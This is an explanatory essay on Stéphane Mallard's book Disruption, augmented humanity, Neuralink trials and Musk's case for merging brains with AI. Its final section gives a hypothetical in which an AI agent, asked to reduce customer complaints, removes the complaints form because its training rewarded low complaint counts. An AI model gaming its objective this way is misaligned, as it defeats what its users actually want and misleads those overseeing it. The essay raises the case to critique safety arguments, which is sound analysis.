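# Stéphane Mallard on augmented humanity and transhumanism

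## Who Stéphane Mallard is and what "augmented humanity" means

Stéphane Mallard is a French entrepreneur, author and public speaker who focuses on how artificial intelligence and digital technology affect work and daily life. His book *Disruption: Intelligence artificielle, fin du salariat, humanité augmentée* (Dunod, 2018) has a subtitle that translates as "artificial intelligence, the end of salaried work, augmented humanity". "Augmented humanity" means people who use technology to extend their abilities. The technology can be a wearable device, an implant, a drug, or an external aid such as a phone that gives directions. The idea is closely related to transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind.

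### Career

Mallard has degrees from the Université du Québec à Montréal and Sciences Po, the Paris university for political and social sciences, according to Dunod's author page, *Stéphane Mallard*. The booking agency A-Speakers, in its profile *Stéphane Mallard*, adds that the Montreal degree was in economics and the Paris one was a master's. It also says that he learned to code at twelve and held several jobs in digital transformation (rebuilding a company's routines around software) at consulting, financial and technology firms. Neither source names an employer.

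In 2018 he founded a company called Casual Shake. It seems to be mainly the business through which he gives talks, judging from a promotional article on the fashion site DN-Africa, *Stéphane Mallard announced the opportunities offered by the digital revolution* (2023). He speaks in Europe and the United States to companies, the selective French colleges known as grandes écoles, and the general public. DN-Africa reports more than 600 talks, a publicity figure that is probably reliable only as an order of magnitude.

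The speakers' agency A-Speakers markets Mallard as an enthusiastic and slightly provocative "digital evangelist" who believes that technology creates a brighter future for everyone and that its problems are manageable. The agency also reports that he likes to compare his talk to reading fifty books in an hour. That is a sales line, but it suggests that he digests a lot of other people's thinking about technology and delivers it fast. None of the biographies mentions research of his own in AI, neuroscience or philosophy.

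Réseau Entreprendre, a French network that supports people starting companies, invited Mallard to speak in Toulouse at the twentieth anniversary of its Occitanie Garonne branch. He told an audience of about 300 that new technologies force a change in how people understand work and business. He said the internet giants' methods are effective but look wrong at first sight, and told entrepreneurs they would have to "learn to think against yourselves" to use them. He added that everyone must work on the ability to make their own revolution. In the organiser's account, all of this concerns how to run a business, with no mention of implants, drugs or enhanced bodies.

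### The book

Dunod's author page dates *Disruption* to July 2019, but that is probably a reissue, because Vincent Mariscal, a researcher at the Université catholique de Louvain who studies the language of management, cited a 2018 edition in February 2019. The jury of the Prix de l'Académie des Sciences Commerciales, a French prize for business books, singled the book out in 2019, though Dunod does not claim that it won.

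The table of contents on Dunod's catalogue page for *Disruption* has three parts:

- "Disruption technologique", on technology. Its chapters cover technology that is everywhere and comes to know everything, devices that people control by thought, the AI revolution, and intelligent assistants.
- "Disruption des repères", on the overturning of the reference points by which people find their way. Here Mallard deals with the death of salaried work, four demands that disruption makes, the "Darwinian" character of digital business, the displacement of expertise by empathy and attention, and exponential acceleration.
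- "Disruptez-vous pour éviter de vous faire disrupter", on disrupting yourself before somebody else does it to you. Three chapters concern hiring, entrepreneurial thinking and company culture. The last is on meditation, neuroscience and drugs.

The phrase "humanité augmentée" appears in the book's subtitle but in none of its chapter titles. Dunod's blurb also omits it, repeating the subtitle's first two items (artificial intelligence and the end of salaried work) but replacing the third with "inversion de tous les repères". The theme is most likely to appear in the chapter on thought control near the start and the one on meditation and drugs at the very end.

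The book's central term is "disruption", by which Mallard means technology overturning trades, firms and habits. On the second page he writes, "Tout est disruptable et tout doit être disrupté" (everything can be disrupted and everything must be). In the third part, he addresses this demand for disruption directly to the reader.

Mallard believes that salaried employment will inevitably disappear and that people will instead earn their living task by task, through digital platforms where AI systems assign the jobs. He expects this to affect the most qualified workers too, including lawyers, doctors, university professors and even heads of companies.

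Mallard's reasons concern incentives, according to Mariscal (2019) in *« Libération » et « fin » du salariat*. An employee accepts a lower standard of living than an entrepreneur's in exchange for security, and may then care more about comfort than about the firm's success. Someone who works from task to task depends on reputation, and algorithms can measure the results directly, so the worker's interests align with the company's. Mallard even predicts that being an employee will become a synonym for incompetence.

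Mariscal thinks salaried status could well vanish in the near future, but he rejects the idea that this would free anyone. In his view, a person who depends on a platform for the next job is still subordinate, more completely than before, and has fewer colleagues to resist with. He also doesn't find the vision very new. After reading *Disruption* alongside some fifty manuals of management and communication from 1981 to 2011, he concluded that Mallard openly states a hostility to salaried status that the earlier authors had left implicit. He finds it odd that Mallard scorns the big bureaucratic multinational while praising Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, who built multinationals.

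That dispute also bears on augmentation, although Mariscal doesn't make the connection. If people are paid task by task according to measured performance, they have a strong reason to take whatever improves it, which makes it harder to call their choice free.

### The evidence for his views

The record consists of one book, some recorded talks, descriptions from Mallard's publisher, Dunod, and his agents, and one close reading by a scholar, Mariscal. The book is Mallard's considered statement as of 2018 and the strongest evidence of his views. The talks are also in his own words, but he chose them for effect in front of a live audience, so a bold line from the stage is weaker evidence of a settled position than a printed passage. Dunod and the agencies are good sources for dates, titles and career, but their descriptions of his beliefs are marketing copy until a text of his own backs them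 up. Chapter titles also need care, since a chapter on devices that people control by thought doesn't make its author an advocate of brain implants. Mariscal supplies quotations with page numbers, which makes him the best outside check on the book, but he is a critic with his own thesis about management language. He quotes nothing on augmentation, and the highest page he cites is 101, where Mallard is still discussing the end of salaried work.

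It's hard to tell whether augmentation is still one of Mallard's themes. The latest dated mention of him is the DN-Africa article of 5 November 2023, which also advertises a Paris event on "no-code" software (tools for building applications without programming) where he was a speaker. The site files the article under "augmented humanity" and repeats the book's subtitle, but the article mentions augmentation only in passing and takes much of the rest from Dunod's blurb. His listed favourite topics are disruption, artificial intelligence and public speaking. No book, article or talk of his from 2024 to 2026 has come to light. The cautious reading is that augmented humanity is a theme of the 2018 book that still appears in his publicity because it's part of the title. He may have said more about it on stage since then.

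### The basic terms

The phrase was already in use three years before Mallard's book. In *Homme augmenté* (2015), Fondation Télécom used "humanité augmentée" for a field of public debate and named the gynaecologist René Frydman, known for France's first test-tube baby, as an active participant. One of the foundation's examples was Halo Neuroscience, a start-up then developing a device to stimulate the brain with electromagnetic pulses while people learn and memorise.

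How much "augmented humanity" covers depends on whether outside aids count. In *L'homme augmenté existe déjà !* (2017), a conversation with Maxime Derian, the interviewer wonders whether we aren't augmented already, since we can cure terrible illnesses and talk to anyone in the world. In this broad sense, the phrase already describes nearly everybody with a phone. If the technology has to change the body or brain, the phrase covers only a small number of people and many things that are still planned. The intelligent assistants in Mallard's first part, by which he means AI that has information about its user, anticipates requests and deals with firms on the user's behalf, augment a person only in the broad sense. That is the sense used here.

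Human enhancement is a narrower term for using technology to raise a healthy person's abilities rather than restore lost ones. A cochlear implant is repair, because it turns sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve so that a deaf person can hear. An implant that let a healthy student remember every page she reads would be enhancement, though no such device exists yet. Repair and enhancement differ in purpose, and the same hardware can serve both. Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, works with patients and also aims to raise human intelligence by connecting brains to AI.

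A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into commands for a machine, and in some cases sends signals back. *L'humain augmenté*, from Inserm, France's national institute for health research, explains that sensors record the activity and a computer decodes it into a command. Researchers have used such systems to help paralysed people control their walking, operate things at a distance, or express themselves through a computer. According to Inserm, more invasive equipment picks up more precise information and allows finer control, but raises more worry about harmful effects. Brain implants are at the invasive end. France's biomedicine agency devoted an issue of its *Lettre de la biomédecine* to them, to inform policymakers ahead of a revision of the country's bioethics law.

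These devices began as repair, and there is some disagreement about how far they have moved beyond it. The UN's *Neurotechnologie* (2025) says that recent advances take brain-computer interfaces past restoring sensation and movement, towards more advanced levels of cognition, with brain and AI adapting to each other. Yet it cites a case from early 2024 that looks much closer to repair, in which Neuralink implanted a device that let a patient control computer programs by thought alone. The case shows that the link works in a person, but not that it makes a healthy mind more capable.

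Transhumanism is a view about this technology, and people can use the technology without holding that view. Getting a hearing aid doesn't make someone a transhumanist, but a person who thinks everybody should be able to have night vision, and that humanity would be better for it, is close to being one. *Transhumanisme*, a critical article in CNRS Le Journal, describes the movement's aim as using biology and AI to transform or surpass the human being and create one with superior capacities. The change would begin with individuals but also happen collectively, until there was a new humanity. Examples range from seeing in the dark, never getting tired and not breaking a hip in a fall to having a prodigious memory or chips in the brain.

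The being that transhumanists hope for is sometimes called "post-human". The term can cause confusion with critical posthumanism, an academic current with other concerns, whose followers may not want to enhance humans at all. One of its questions, according to Herbrechter (2025) in *Ouverture*, is how an ethics and a politics that no longer put humans at the centre could meet challenges like climate change, a new eugenics and "autonomous" artificial intelligence.

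The last term is superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at most intellectual tasks. A familiar small-scale example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It beat Fan Hui in 2015, Lee Sedol in 2016 and the world champion Ke Jie in 2017, according to the French presentation *IA en questions*. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, so it falls well short of the full definition. The same presentation lists voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa among the technologies that were progressing slowly, in contrast to Mallard's 2018 forecasts for assistants.

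The broader sense is now part of ordinary French political argument. In the interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, the physician and essayist Laurent Alexandre expects AI to exceed the intelligence of nearly all humans in 2027. He cites mathematics researchers who had said AI would never solve high-level problems and have since found that it can outdo them.

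## How Mallard gets from artificial intelligence to augmented people

In outline, *Disruption* argues that AI is taking over most of what experts know, faster and faster, and that people must therefore change themselves before this ruins them. The steps below follow the order of the book. Some are based on Mallard's own sentences, others only on chapter titles in Dunod's catalogue. The titles don't include his reasons, so most of the links between the steps are inferred.

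### The argument in six steps

1. Technology moves from ubiquity to "omniscience". The basis is a chapter title. It probably means that once phones, sensors and software go everywhere with people, they record enough for a computer to work out what each person does and wants. Mallard's expectation that algorithms will measure workers' results directly fits this reading.
2. People come to control technology by thought. This too is only a title, "Vers des technologies contrôlées par la pensée", and its first word ("towards") suggests a direction of travel, not a finished product. That thought would take over from the screen and the voice is inference.
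3. Intelligent assistants anticipate what their users want. Here Mallard's own text survives, in passages that Mariscal quotes. Future assistants will also answer creatively, and communication will become "directe, fluide, rapide, plaisante et surtout pertinente" (direct, fluid, fast, pleasant and above all relevant). Firms will have to fight for a place with each customer's assistant. If a firm disappoints, the assistant "n'hésitera pas à mettre fin à la relation" (will not hesitate to end the relationship), and a firm that loses the relationship will disappear.
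4. Empathy and attention sweep away knowledge and expertise. That is a chapter title, and Mallard's text supports half of it, since he expects AI to reach doctors and lawyers. Why empathy should be what remains is inference. Presumably a machine can hold the knowledge, but the client still wants a person. The idea is common in the genre: Mariscal (2024), in *L'aiguillon de la fin*, examined a set of books on the future of work and found that they leave empathy as the only valuable human skill.
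5. Change accelerates exponentially, which a chapter title calls "your new norm".
6. People must disrupt themselves, as Mallard tells both his readers and his Toulouse audience. In Réseau Entreprendre's *To celebrate its 20th anniversary*, an account of that talk, he promises a new world of "exceptional experience, fluidity and ease". Dunod's blurb is darker: people should disrupt themselves so as not to disappear.

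The argument relies heavily on a vague claim about exponential acceleration. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. An ability that doubles each year is 32 times as large after five years, and no course of study can keep up with that. But many things that matter at work can't grow this way. For example, a system that already gets 90% of diagnoses right can't double its accuracy.

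French readers had heard this complaint before the book came out. In *La banalisation des exponentielles et des disruptions*, a 2015 post on his technology blog Opinions Libres, the consultant Olivier Ezratty points out that not every new technology becomes mainstream, citing 3D printing at home. He also doubts that the internet giants innovate ten times more at each stage, and notes that Apple's then-new iPhone 6S had two main technical changes.

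Later events have supported Mallard more on AI than on his other subjects. A December column in Journal du Net, *En IA, une année compte désormais double, bientôt triple* (2026), warns that planners who leave out the automation of AI research will underestimate how fast capabilities change. When AI does part of the research that produces the next AI, there is good reason to expect progress to accelerate, though not at any particular rate.

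### Three kinds of augmentation

Three different things in the book could count as augmenting a person: an assistant outside the body, a device the user controls by thought, and a mind altered by meditation, neuroscience or drugs.

The assistant gives its user more knowledge and foresight, and some bargaining power. It doesn't alter her body, but it may still change her in other ways. In *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine (2026) start from the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is neither good nor bad, but not neutral either, and discuss the psychological and social changes that AI brings. Someone whose assistant has chosen her bank, insurer and electricity supplier for ten years may well have lost the habit of comparing them.

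Thought control gives users a quicker or hands-free way to enter commands but no new knowledge, so it's only as useful as the machine it controls. Mallard's chapter title doesn't make clear whether he had surgery in mind. Shortly after Musk founded Neuralink, Opinions Libres' *Ces startups qui veulent bidouiller le cerveau* described for French readers the tiny electrodes that the company planned to use, and also a start-up that wanted to read the brain with an imaging sensor. Either method would fit the title. The working devices are medical so far. For example, the foresight organisation Futuribles describes an implant that lets its wearer operate a numeric keypad by thought.

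Mallard takes up the altered mind in the last chapter, "Méditation, neurosciences et drogue : la contre-culture du disrupteur". The public record gives only the chapter's title, which doesn't name the drugs or show whether Mallard recommends them, reports on people who take them, or warns against them. Since the chapter closes the part on disrupting oneself, its likeliest purpose is to loosen habits so that a person can think against herself, as Mallard asked the Toulouse entrepreneurs to do. "Counter-culture" also suggests a break with convention more than a higher IQ.

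Research on these practices mostly concerns treatment. The newsletter of the Société des Neurosciences, the French neuroscience society, reports that standardised eight-week meditation programmes work against depression, addiction and anxiety, and ease the psychological symptoms of chronic pain. Inserm's *Conscience* (2022) describes hypnosis, meditation, trance and psychedelics as ways to "disturb" consciousness, in the hope of freeing patients from harmful mental states. Helping an anxious patient back to calm is repair, and results in patients don't show whether the same practice makes a healthy manager more original.

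Mallard's argument depends on the AI assistant, because without it experts would keep their value and nobody would have to change. The argument doesn't depend on controlling the assistant by thought, since users can type or talk to it. It does require people to change themselves somehow, but they could do that by retraining or starting a different business, without taking drugs. The argument therefore supports augmented humanity only in the broad sense, which includes anybody with a phone.

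To get further, Mallard would need another premise, for instance that ordinary learning is too slow to keep pace with AI. He may have intended the chapter on exponential acceleration to supply it. But then meditation and drugs would probably be too slow as well, since they work on the same brain with the same biological limits. Only a much closer link between brain and AI would solve the problem, and Mallard does not propose one in any of the passages that Mariscal quotes.

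### A doctor's case

A family doctor can illustrate the argument, though the example isn't Mallard's. Her patients' watches record their heart rhythm and sleep, and the laboratory adds its results to the same file. An AI assistant analyses the file and proposes a diagnosis before the patient sits down. Diagnosis took her years to learn, but it now costs little. The skills that remain scarce are getting a frightened patient to describe his symptoms honestly, explaining the result to him, and persuading him to take the pills. She can't regain her old advantage by studying more medicine, because the assistant improves faster than she does. On Mallard's account, she has to rethink her role.

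Augmentation begins with the assistant, but who is augmented depends on whose assistant it is. If the doctor uses it to catch diseases she would have missed, she is augmented. If it belongs to the patient and picks his doctors, as Mallard's passage about firms implies, the patient is augmented and the doctor is a supplier whom software can drop. Thought control would hardly help her, though meditation might if it kept her attentive at the end of a long afternoon.

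The medical profession was asking much the same question the year Mallard's book came out. *Médecins et patients dans le monde des data* (2018), from Cnom, the national council of the French medical order, has a section on the tools of the future "augmented" doctor and another headed "Docteur IA ou Docteur + IA ?" (Doctor AI, or doctor plus AI?). Mallard's chapter title, in which expertise is swept away, is much closer to "Doctor AI".

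The argument for keeping doctors' skills is that somebody has to notice when the machine fails. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'IA, c'est un service rendu aux patients*, Stéphane Oustric of the medical order cites a radiotherapy specialist's example. AI can trace the outline of a tumour ten to a hundred times faster than a doctor, but if the tool breaks down, the doctor must be able to do it by hand. He argues that patients will lose out if older doctors don't pass that skill on. Doctors also need their skills when the tool makes a mistake without breaking down, because a doctor who can no longer diagnose can't tell that the assistant's diagnosis is wrong.

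Empathy may not protect human jobs either. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une IA pourrait recevoir un prix Nobel*, an interview about a book on medicine in 2041, raises the possibility that AI will learn to simulate emotion better than a human worn out by fifty consultations. Mallard could reply that patients want somebody who actually cares. Some surely do, but a patient who can't tell the difference, or doesn't mind, won't pay extra for real empathy. The Swedish futurologist Magnus Lindkvist differs slightly, saying in Journal du Net's *Pour survivre à l'IA, votre métier doit ressembler à celui d'un dentiste* (2026) that the jobs that survive will resemble a dentist's or a priest's. The priest fits Mallard's chapter better than the dentist does, because the dentist also works with her hands.

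The example also shows that AI may take over one task and leave the rest of the job intact. SKEMA Publika's *IA et travail* (2026), a report from a French business school's think tank, calls the debate over AI and employment badly framed and focuses on how tasks change rather than on which jobs are threatened. It also holds that not all employees will be augmented, which is a problem for the term "augmented humanity" because it implies that everyone will be.

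### Mariscal's objections and Mallard's best reply

Mariscal's most original objection concerns language. The voice assistants of 2018 only answered requests. He argues that a machine would need "prévisibilité totale", total predictability in what people say to it, to anticipate their requests. He traces this ambition to cybernetics, the theory of control and communication that the mathematician Norbert Wiener launched in 1948, and to the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver drew from it a year later. Their theory originally dealt with the telegraph, and Weaver connected it to speech only afterwards. Mariscal says that human speech is by nature subjective and fallible, and that perfect mutual understanding doesn't exist. He sees behind Mallard's promise of fluid communication an old aim of making conversation, and with it human relations, as rational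 and profitable as possible.

Mallard concedes that an AI may one day understand a person without fault, though he writes that people will never understand an AI that well. He also expects technology to fulfil the cybernetic dream fairly soon. He thinks the assistants will work, but in a way that makes people more transparent to machines than machines are to people.

Mallard's best reply is that anticipation doesn't require total predictability. A language model assigns probabilities to what might come next and can be useful even when its predictions are uncertain. An assistant that correctly guessed nine times out of ten that its user wanted to renew a prescription, and asked her the tenth time, would have anticipated her request without understanding her perfectly. Such models also learn from text full of the slips and ambiguities that Mariscal has in mind. This seems to answer the point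 about predictability, but the imbalance remains, and it becomes more serious once the assistant can end contracts for a user who can't understand why it does so.

Mariscal's other complaint is that Mallard presents change as inevitable. The management manuals he studied did the same with computers in the 1970s and 1980s and with the internet in the late 1990s. They praised people who went along with the change as innovators, sometimes even as "poets" or "artists". They mostly dismissed those who resisted as conservatives or technophobes, which makes refusal look like a character flaw and lets people avoid answering the reasons for it.

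Jarrige (2025) makes a similar argument in *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, a review of the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell's *Un taylorisme augmenté*. Jarrige argues that AI splits work into ever smaller tasks, but that this isn't inevitable and workers can resist it. In Carbonell's title, technology augments Taylorism, the system of breaking factory work into timed and supervised pieces, rather than the worker.

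It is also odd for Mallard to add in his slogan that technology must disrupt everything if it is going to do so anyway. He could answer that no single doctor or firm can stop the change, so each does better to move early. That is reasonable advice for entrepreneurs, but it gives people a reason to adapt without giving them one to welcome the outcome. It also doesn't apply to a parliament or a medical order, which can change the conditions for everyone at once.

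### The forecast about assistants in 2026

In the passages that Mariscal quotes, Mallard does not say when his assistants will arrive, which makes the forecast hard to refute. It had three parts, and some have held up better than others.

Creative answers have arrived, and they go far beyond anything Siri or Alexa could do in 2018.

So far, AI only partly anticipates what people want. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of actions rather than just answer questions, now complete long pieces of work with little supervision, especially in programming. But a person usually still sets the task. In *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, Laurent Alexandre says that agents are profoundly changing the daily work of managers and many other professionals, and that AI's great weakness, making things up, is disappearing. His claims call for some caution because he is campaigning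 for France to adapt faster. Even a rare mistake also does more damage when the software acts on it. People direct these agents by typing and talking, which confirms that the argument doesn't depend on controlling machines by thought.

Mallard's prediction that assistants will drop disappointing firms, and that those firms will vanish as a result, is the least supported part of his argument. Agents can compare offers and place orders, but that is far from deciding which companies survive. Mallard also assumes that the assistant serves only its user, although the company that supplies it has its own commercial interests.

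Mallard's claim about expertise has mixed support. Alexandre says that AI already treats patients better than doctors do in some fields. Roucoux (2025), in *L'IA médicale, toujours en quête de maturité*, found medical AI still immature after nearly 65 years, but that finding is more than a year old and the field changes quickly.

Le Monde Informatique's *Les entreprises qui n'embauchent plus de jeunes sont mortes* (2026) reports a study by the business school HEC with the Banque de France, which found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the professions most exposed to AI. The figure alone doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of the wider economy. It also concerns beginners, and a firm that hires fewer of them may be relying more on its existing experts. Éric Boisson, who runs the digital consultancy Zol, warns in the same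 article that companies that no longer hire young people will be dead in ten or fifteen years. His warning makes most sense if companies will still need experienced people, but Mallard's chapter title implies that they won't.

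## Superhuman AI and the idea of merging with machines

Mallard expects AI to take over jobs ranging from doctor to head of a company. An AI that did all of them better than the best people would be superhuman in nearly the full sense. Elon Musk starts from a similar forecast and concludes that people should join their brains to AI, but Mallard's quoted conclusions are about careers and companies.

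### Mallard on AI that surpasses people

Mallard's boldest claim is that AI systems can assign work to people, which is a large part of a manager's job. He calls this "micro-intérim digital" (digital micro-temping), a phrase that Mariscal quotes. Musk worries about how quickly people can give instructions to AI, but in the labour market Mallard describes, AI mostly gives instructions to people.

Mallard concedes that people will never fully understand AI. Many fears of losing control start from the same idea, since it's hard to supervise a system that nobody understands. Mallard doesn't discuss loss of control, deliberate misuse or human extinction in any of the quoted passages, chapter titles or profiles, but he may do so in the book's chapter on the AI revolution.

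The dangers he does describe threaten firms and careers. Business speakers like to call such dangers existential, which can mislead. Unlike extinction, a bankruptcy leaves people able to recover, since the firm's staff can look for other work and its customers can buy elsewhere.

His agents and publisher present him as an optimist. A-Speakers gives his message as "Artificial Intelligence will disrupt everything" but doesn't name any of the "addressable challenges" it says he foresees. Dunod quotes a line from a programme on the television channel C8 saying that everyone is affected by this revolution, and "c'est ça la bonne nouvelle" (that's the good news). Dunod lists the line as press coverage and doesn't name the speaker, who could be Mallard or the presenter. If it was Mallard, he probably meant that nobody has to adapt alone, and he probably didn't think the revolution might kill everyone.

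No source shows Mallard arguing that people should merge with AI. The closest is his chapter title about technologies controlled by thought, but moving a cursor by thought doesn't merge a person with the computer any more than using a mouse does. His praise for Musk as a company builder doesn't show that he shares Musk's views on brain implants.

### Musk's argument for merging

Musk was already making the argument in public in 2018, the year Mallard's book came out. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says that once humans became much smarter than gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees, they pushed those animals into small corners of the world, and he thinks AI could do the same to humans. He wants Neuralink to achieve "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", which he also calls a "democratization of intelligence" because it would keep any monopoly from controlling intelligence.

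The next step concerns bandwidth, the number of bits a link carries per second. In *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, Musk says that people squeeze complicated ideas into a few syllables and hope the listener can unpack them. He says an AI that communicates at terabits per second would get bored waiting for a human's few words, and that it would be "like talking to a tree". A faster link would let people keep communicating with the AI.

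Musk suggests that a much smarter AI could still need humans as a "source of will". In his simplified account of the brain, the limbic system supplies basic wants such as food and sex, and the far more intelligent cortex works out how to satisfy them. Phones and computers form a third layer that serves the other two. He concludes that anyone with a phone is "already a cyborg", and hopes that AI will join the third layer and keep serving human wants.

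This is close to the broad sense of augmented humanity, and Mallard's intelligent assistant would fit easily into Musk's third layer. But Musk wants to speed up the connection between the layers, while Mallard tells people to change how they think and work.

Musk has presented the idea as a safety measure from early on. According to PC Gamer, he said he began thinking about the human data rate while considering AI safety. In a talk transcribed in Metacast's *Elon Musk Neuralink Update*, he says Neuralink's long-term goal is to reduce the "civilizational risk of AI". According to *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a short item in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, he told Chinese state television in September 2026 that people peak at about 100 bits per second and that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve alignment between people and machines.

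### How long an instruction takes

The bandwidth step is easy to test with arithmetic. Suppose a person wants to give an AI a 300-word instruction. English words average about six characters, counting the space, so the instruction has around 1,800 characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information; after "q", for instance, a "u" adds almost no information. The instruction therefore contains roughly 1,800 bits, and dividing that by the link's rate in bits per second gives the time in seconds needed to send it.

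The best-known estimate of the human rate comes from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), which surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory and arrived at about 10 bits per second for each. Jiang explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) that they counted which key a person presses as information, because it changes the text, but not how hard the person presses it. The figure therefore measures how fast people make choices that affect the outcome, and leaves out the huge amount of nerve and muscle activity needed to carry them out.

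Published figures for implants are rougher. Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes that the final stream of language or commands may carry "only tens of bits per second", however much raw data the electrodes collect. In 2024, Musk described 100 bits per second as still to come and thought a megabit per second might be possible in five years. The table uses 40 bits per second as an example of "tens" and an assumed speaking rate of 150 words a minute.

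| Link | Bits per second | Time for 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 3 minutes |
| Ordinary speech | 15 | 2 minutes |
| Implant, illustrative rate | 40 | 45 seconds |
| Human peak, according to Musk | 100 | 18 seconds |
| Implant, Musk's megabit forecast | 1,000,000 | 0.002 seconds |
| Link between computers, according to Musk | 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.000000002 seconds |

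Musk is right that the gap is enormous. His figure for people is generous, since 100 bits per second would mean speaking 1,000 words a minute. But the size of the gap doesn't show how much people would gain by closing it. AI agents can already work for hours on one instruction. If someone spends two minutes giving an instruction aloud and the agent works on it for eight hours, the talking takes 0.4% of the total time, and even an infinitely fast implant could save no more than that. An implant would matter much more in work that needs a correction every few seconds, such as steering a robot.

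Sending the 300 words is also quicker than deciding what they should be, which can take an hour. At a megabit per second, an implant could send about 167,000 words every second, the length of a long novel, but nobody has that many words of instructions ready to send. Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a Neuralink with a vast number of channels may end up about as fast as a phone call.

One of Musk's figures also supports this. He says that people average less than one bit of output per second over a whole day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens (words or pieces of words). He seems to count each token as one bit, which is too low. But even at six bits per word, a person would have to say 14,400 words a day to average one bit per second, which means talking for 96 minutes, and many people don't talk that much. They could talk for much longer if they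 wanted to, so the link is idle most of the time, and a faster one wouldn't give them more to say.

The best defence of Musk here is that people may think faster than they can speak or type. Zheng and Meister based all their estimates on physical behaviour, and Jiang accepts that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist. Some thoughts are also hard to put into words. An architect who could send the room she imagines, instead of describing it, might save far more than two minutes.

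Jiang doubts that such gains would reach several orders of magnitude, partly because the user still has to confirm what the device reads. The brain prepares words that a person then decides not to say, and an implant that sent them all would be faster but wouldn't express what she wanted to say. Musk also admits that speed has a drawback. Having to compress an idea forces people to work out what is essential, and he expects faster communication to become more verbose.

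Keeping up with a superhuman AI would also require people to take in more information, but learning has limits too. Playing the piano depends on the pianist's hands, hearing and years of corrected mistakes, so copying a pianist's brain activity into another person wouldn't transfer the skill. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into a brain. Such an implant would help people keep up with AI much more than one that only speeds up their typing.

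### Human trials in 2025 and 2026

A swimming accident in 2016 paralysed Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, from the neck down. Before the implant, he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. In January 2024, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking where it should go, although Musk said in 2024 that only 10 to 15% of his electrodes were working. The second recipient's implant had about 400 electrodes providing signals.

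In June 2025 Neuralink showed that participants could move cursors, control robotic arms and play first-person shooters, according to Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025). Arbaugh was using the implant to study languages, do mathematics and write. Bradford Smith has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement, and can't speak. He typed and communicated using brain signals alone.

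Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists two active studies and one that hasn't begun:

- A device-control trial lets people with quadriplegia from a spinal cord injury or ALS operate a computer and a robotic arm.
- A speech trial tries to decode words from the brain activity of people who have largely lost their speech, for example after a stroke.
- A planned vision trial is for people with severe visual impairment. Neuralink has already put a first visual implant into a blind cat.

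In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start a larger study called LINK. The company calls it the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that could support an application to sell the device. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work. The announcement didn't give the new trial's size or length, and the implant is still experimental.

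All of this is repair, in the limited sense that it restores access to computers and conversation. The implant doesn't cure paralysis or bring back natural speech or sensation. The benefit can still be very large, and Arbaugh says he found work through Neuralink. But most of the public evidence consists of company demonstrations and participants' own stories, which can show that a task is possible but not how reliably the average patient can do it.

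Nobody in these trials has received an implant to become more capable than a healthy person. Arbaugh's language study doesn't count as enhancement, because the implant lets him use the computer and he does the learning. Inserm's magazine made a similar distinction in 2024, when it described the first implant and then called Musk's hopes of boosting memory and cognition a "fantasme" (fantasy).

Musk sensibly wants to start with patients, because brain surgery always carries some risk and a paralysed person has far more to gain from taking it. He would consider augmenting healthy people once thousands had used the device for years with minimal risk. But he also wants to give patients more than they lost, including a higher data rate than other people have and eventually sight in infrared or ultraviolet. A paralysed woman who could send text faster than anyone can speak would be enhanced in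 that one respect, so the first enhancement may well happen in a medical trial.

In 2024 Musk said that people with the implant would outperform professional gamers within two years. Published results haven't shown this yet, and the 2025 demonstrations only showed them playing such games. 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), a user-posted article on a Chinese news portal, reports that he now concedes a huge gap between current devices and the link he has in mind, and that the present work mainly tests feasibility.

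### Whether a faster link would make AI safe

The main objection to merging as a safety plan is that a faster link between people and an AI doesn't change what the AI is trying to do. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to reduce customer complaints, and the agent removes the complaints form from the website. If the agent misunderstood, a faster link would help, because the manager could explain sooner and in more detail. But if its training rewarded low complaint numbers whether or not customers were satisfied, the agent may have understood what the manager wanted, and a longer explanation wouldn't fix the problem.

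Musk's comparison with primates supports the objection. Chimpanzees lost their forests because humans wanted the land and mostly didn't care enough about chimpanzees to leave it alone, not because chimpanzees communicated too slowly with humans. The tree comparison has the same weakness, since people cut down some trees and protect others depending on what they value.

Musk comes close to conceding this. He introduces the tree comparison with "in the most benign scenario of AI", and in the 2026 interview he says the link would be too slow even if AI were friendly and willing to serve people. So the bandwidth argument assumes a friendly AI and is about how people could stay useful to it. A plan for reducing civilisational risk would need a reason to expect the AI to be friendly, and the argument doesn't include one.

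He replies that faster communication improves alignment itself. This is partly right, because some failures do come from vague instructions, and people often leave out things they care about because spelling them out is tedious. A faster link could also let a person notice and stop a mistake earlier. But she would still have to understand what the AI was doing, and if it takes thousands of steps while she considers one, she can't check them all, however fast the link is.

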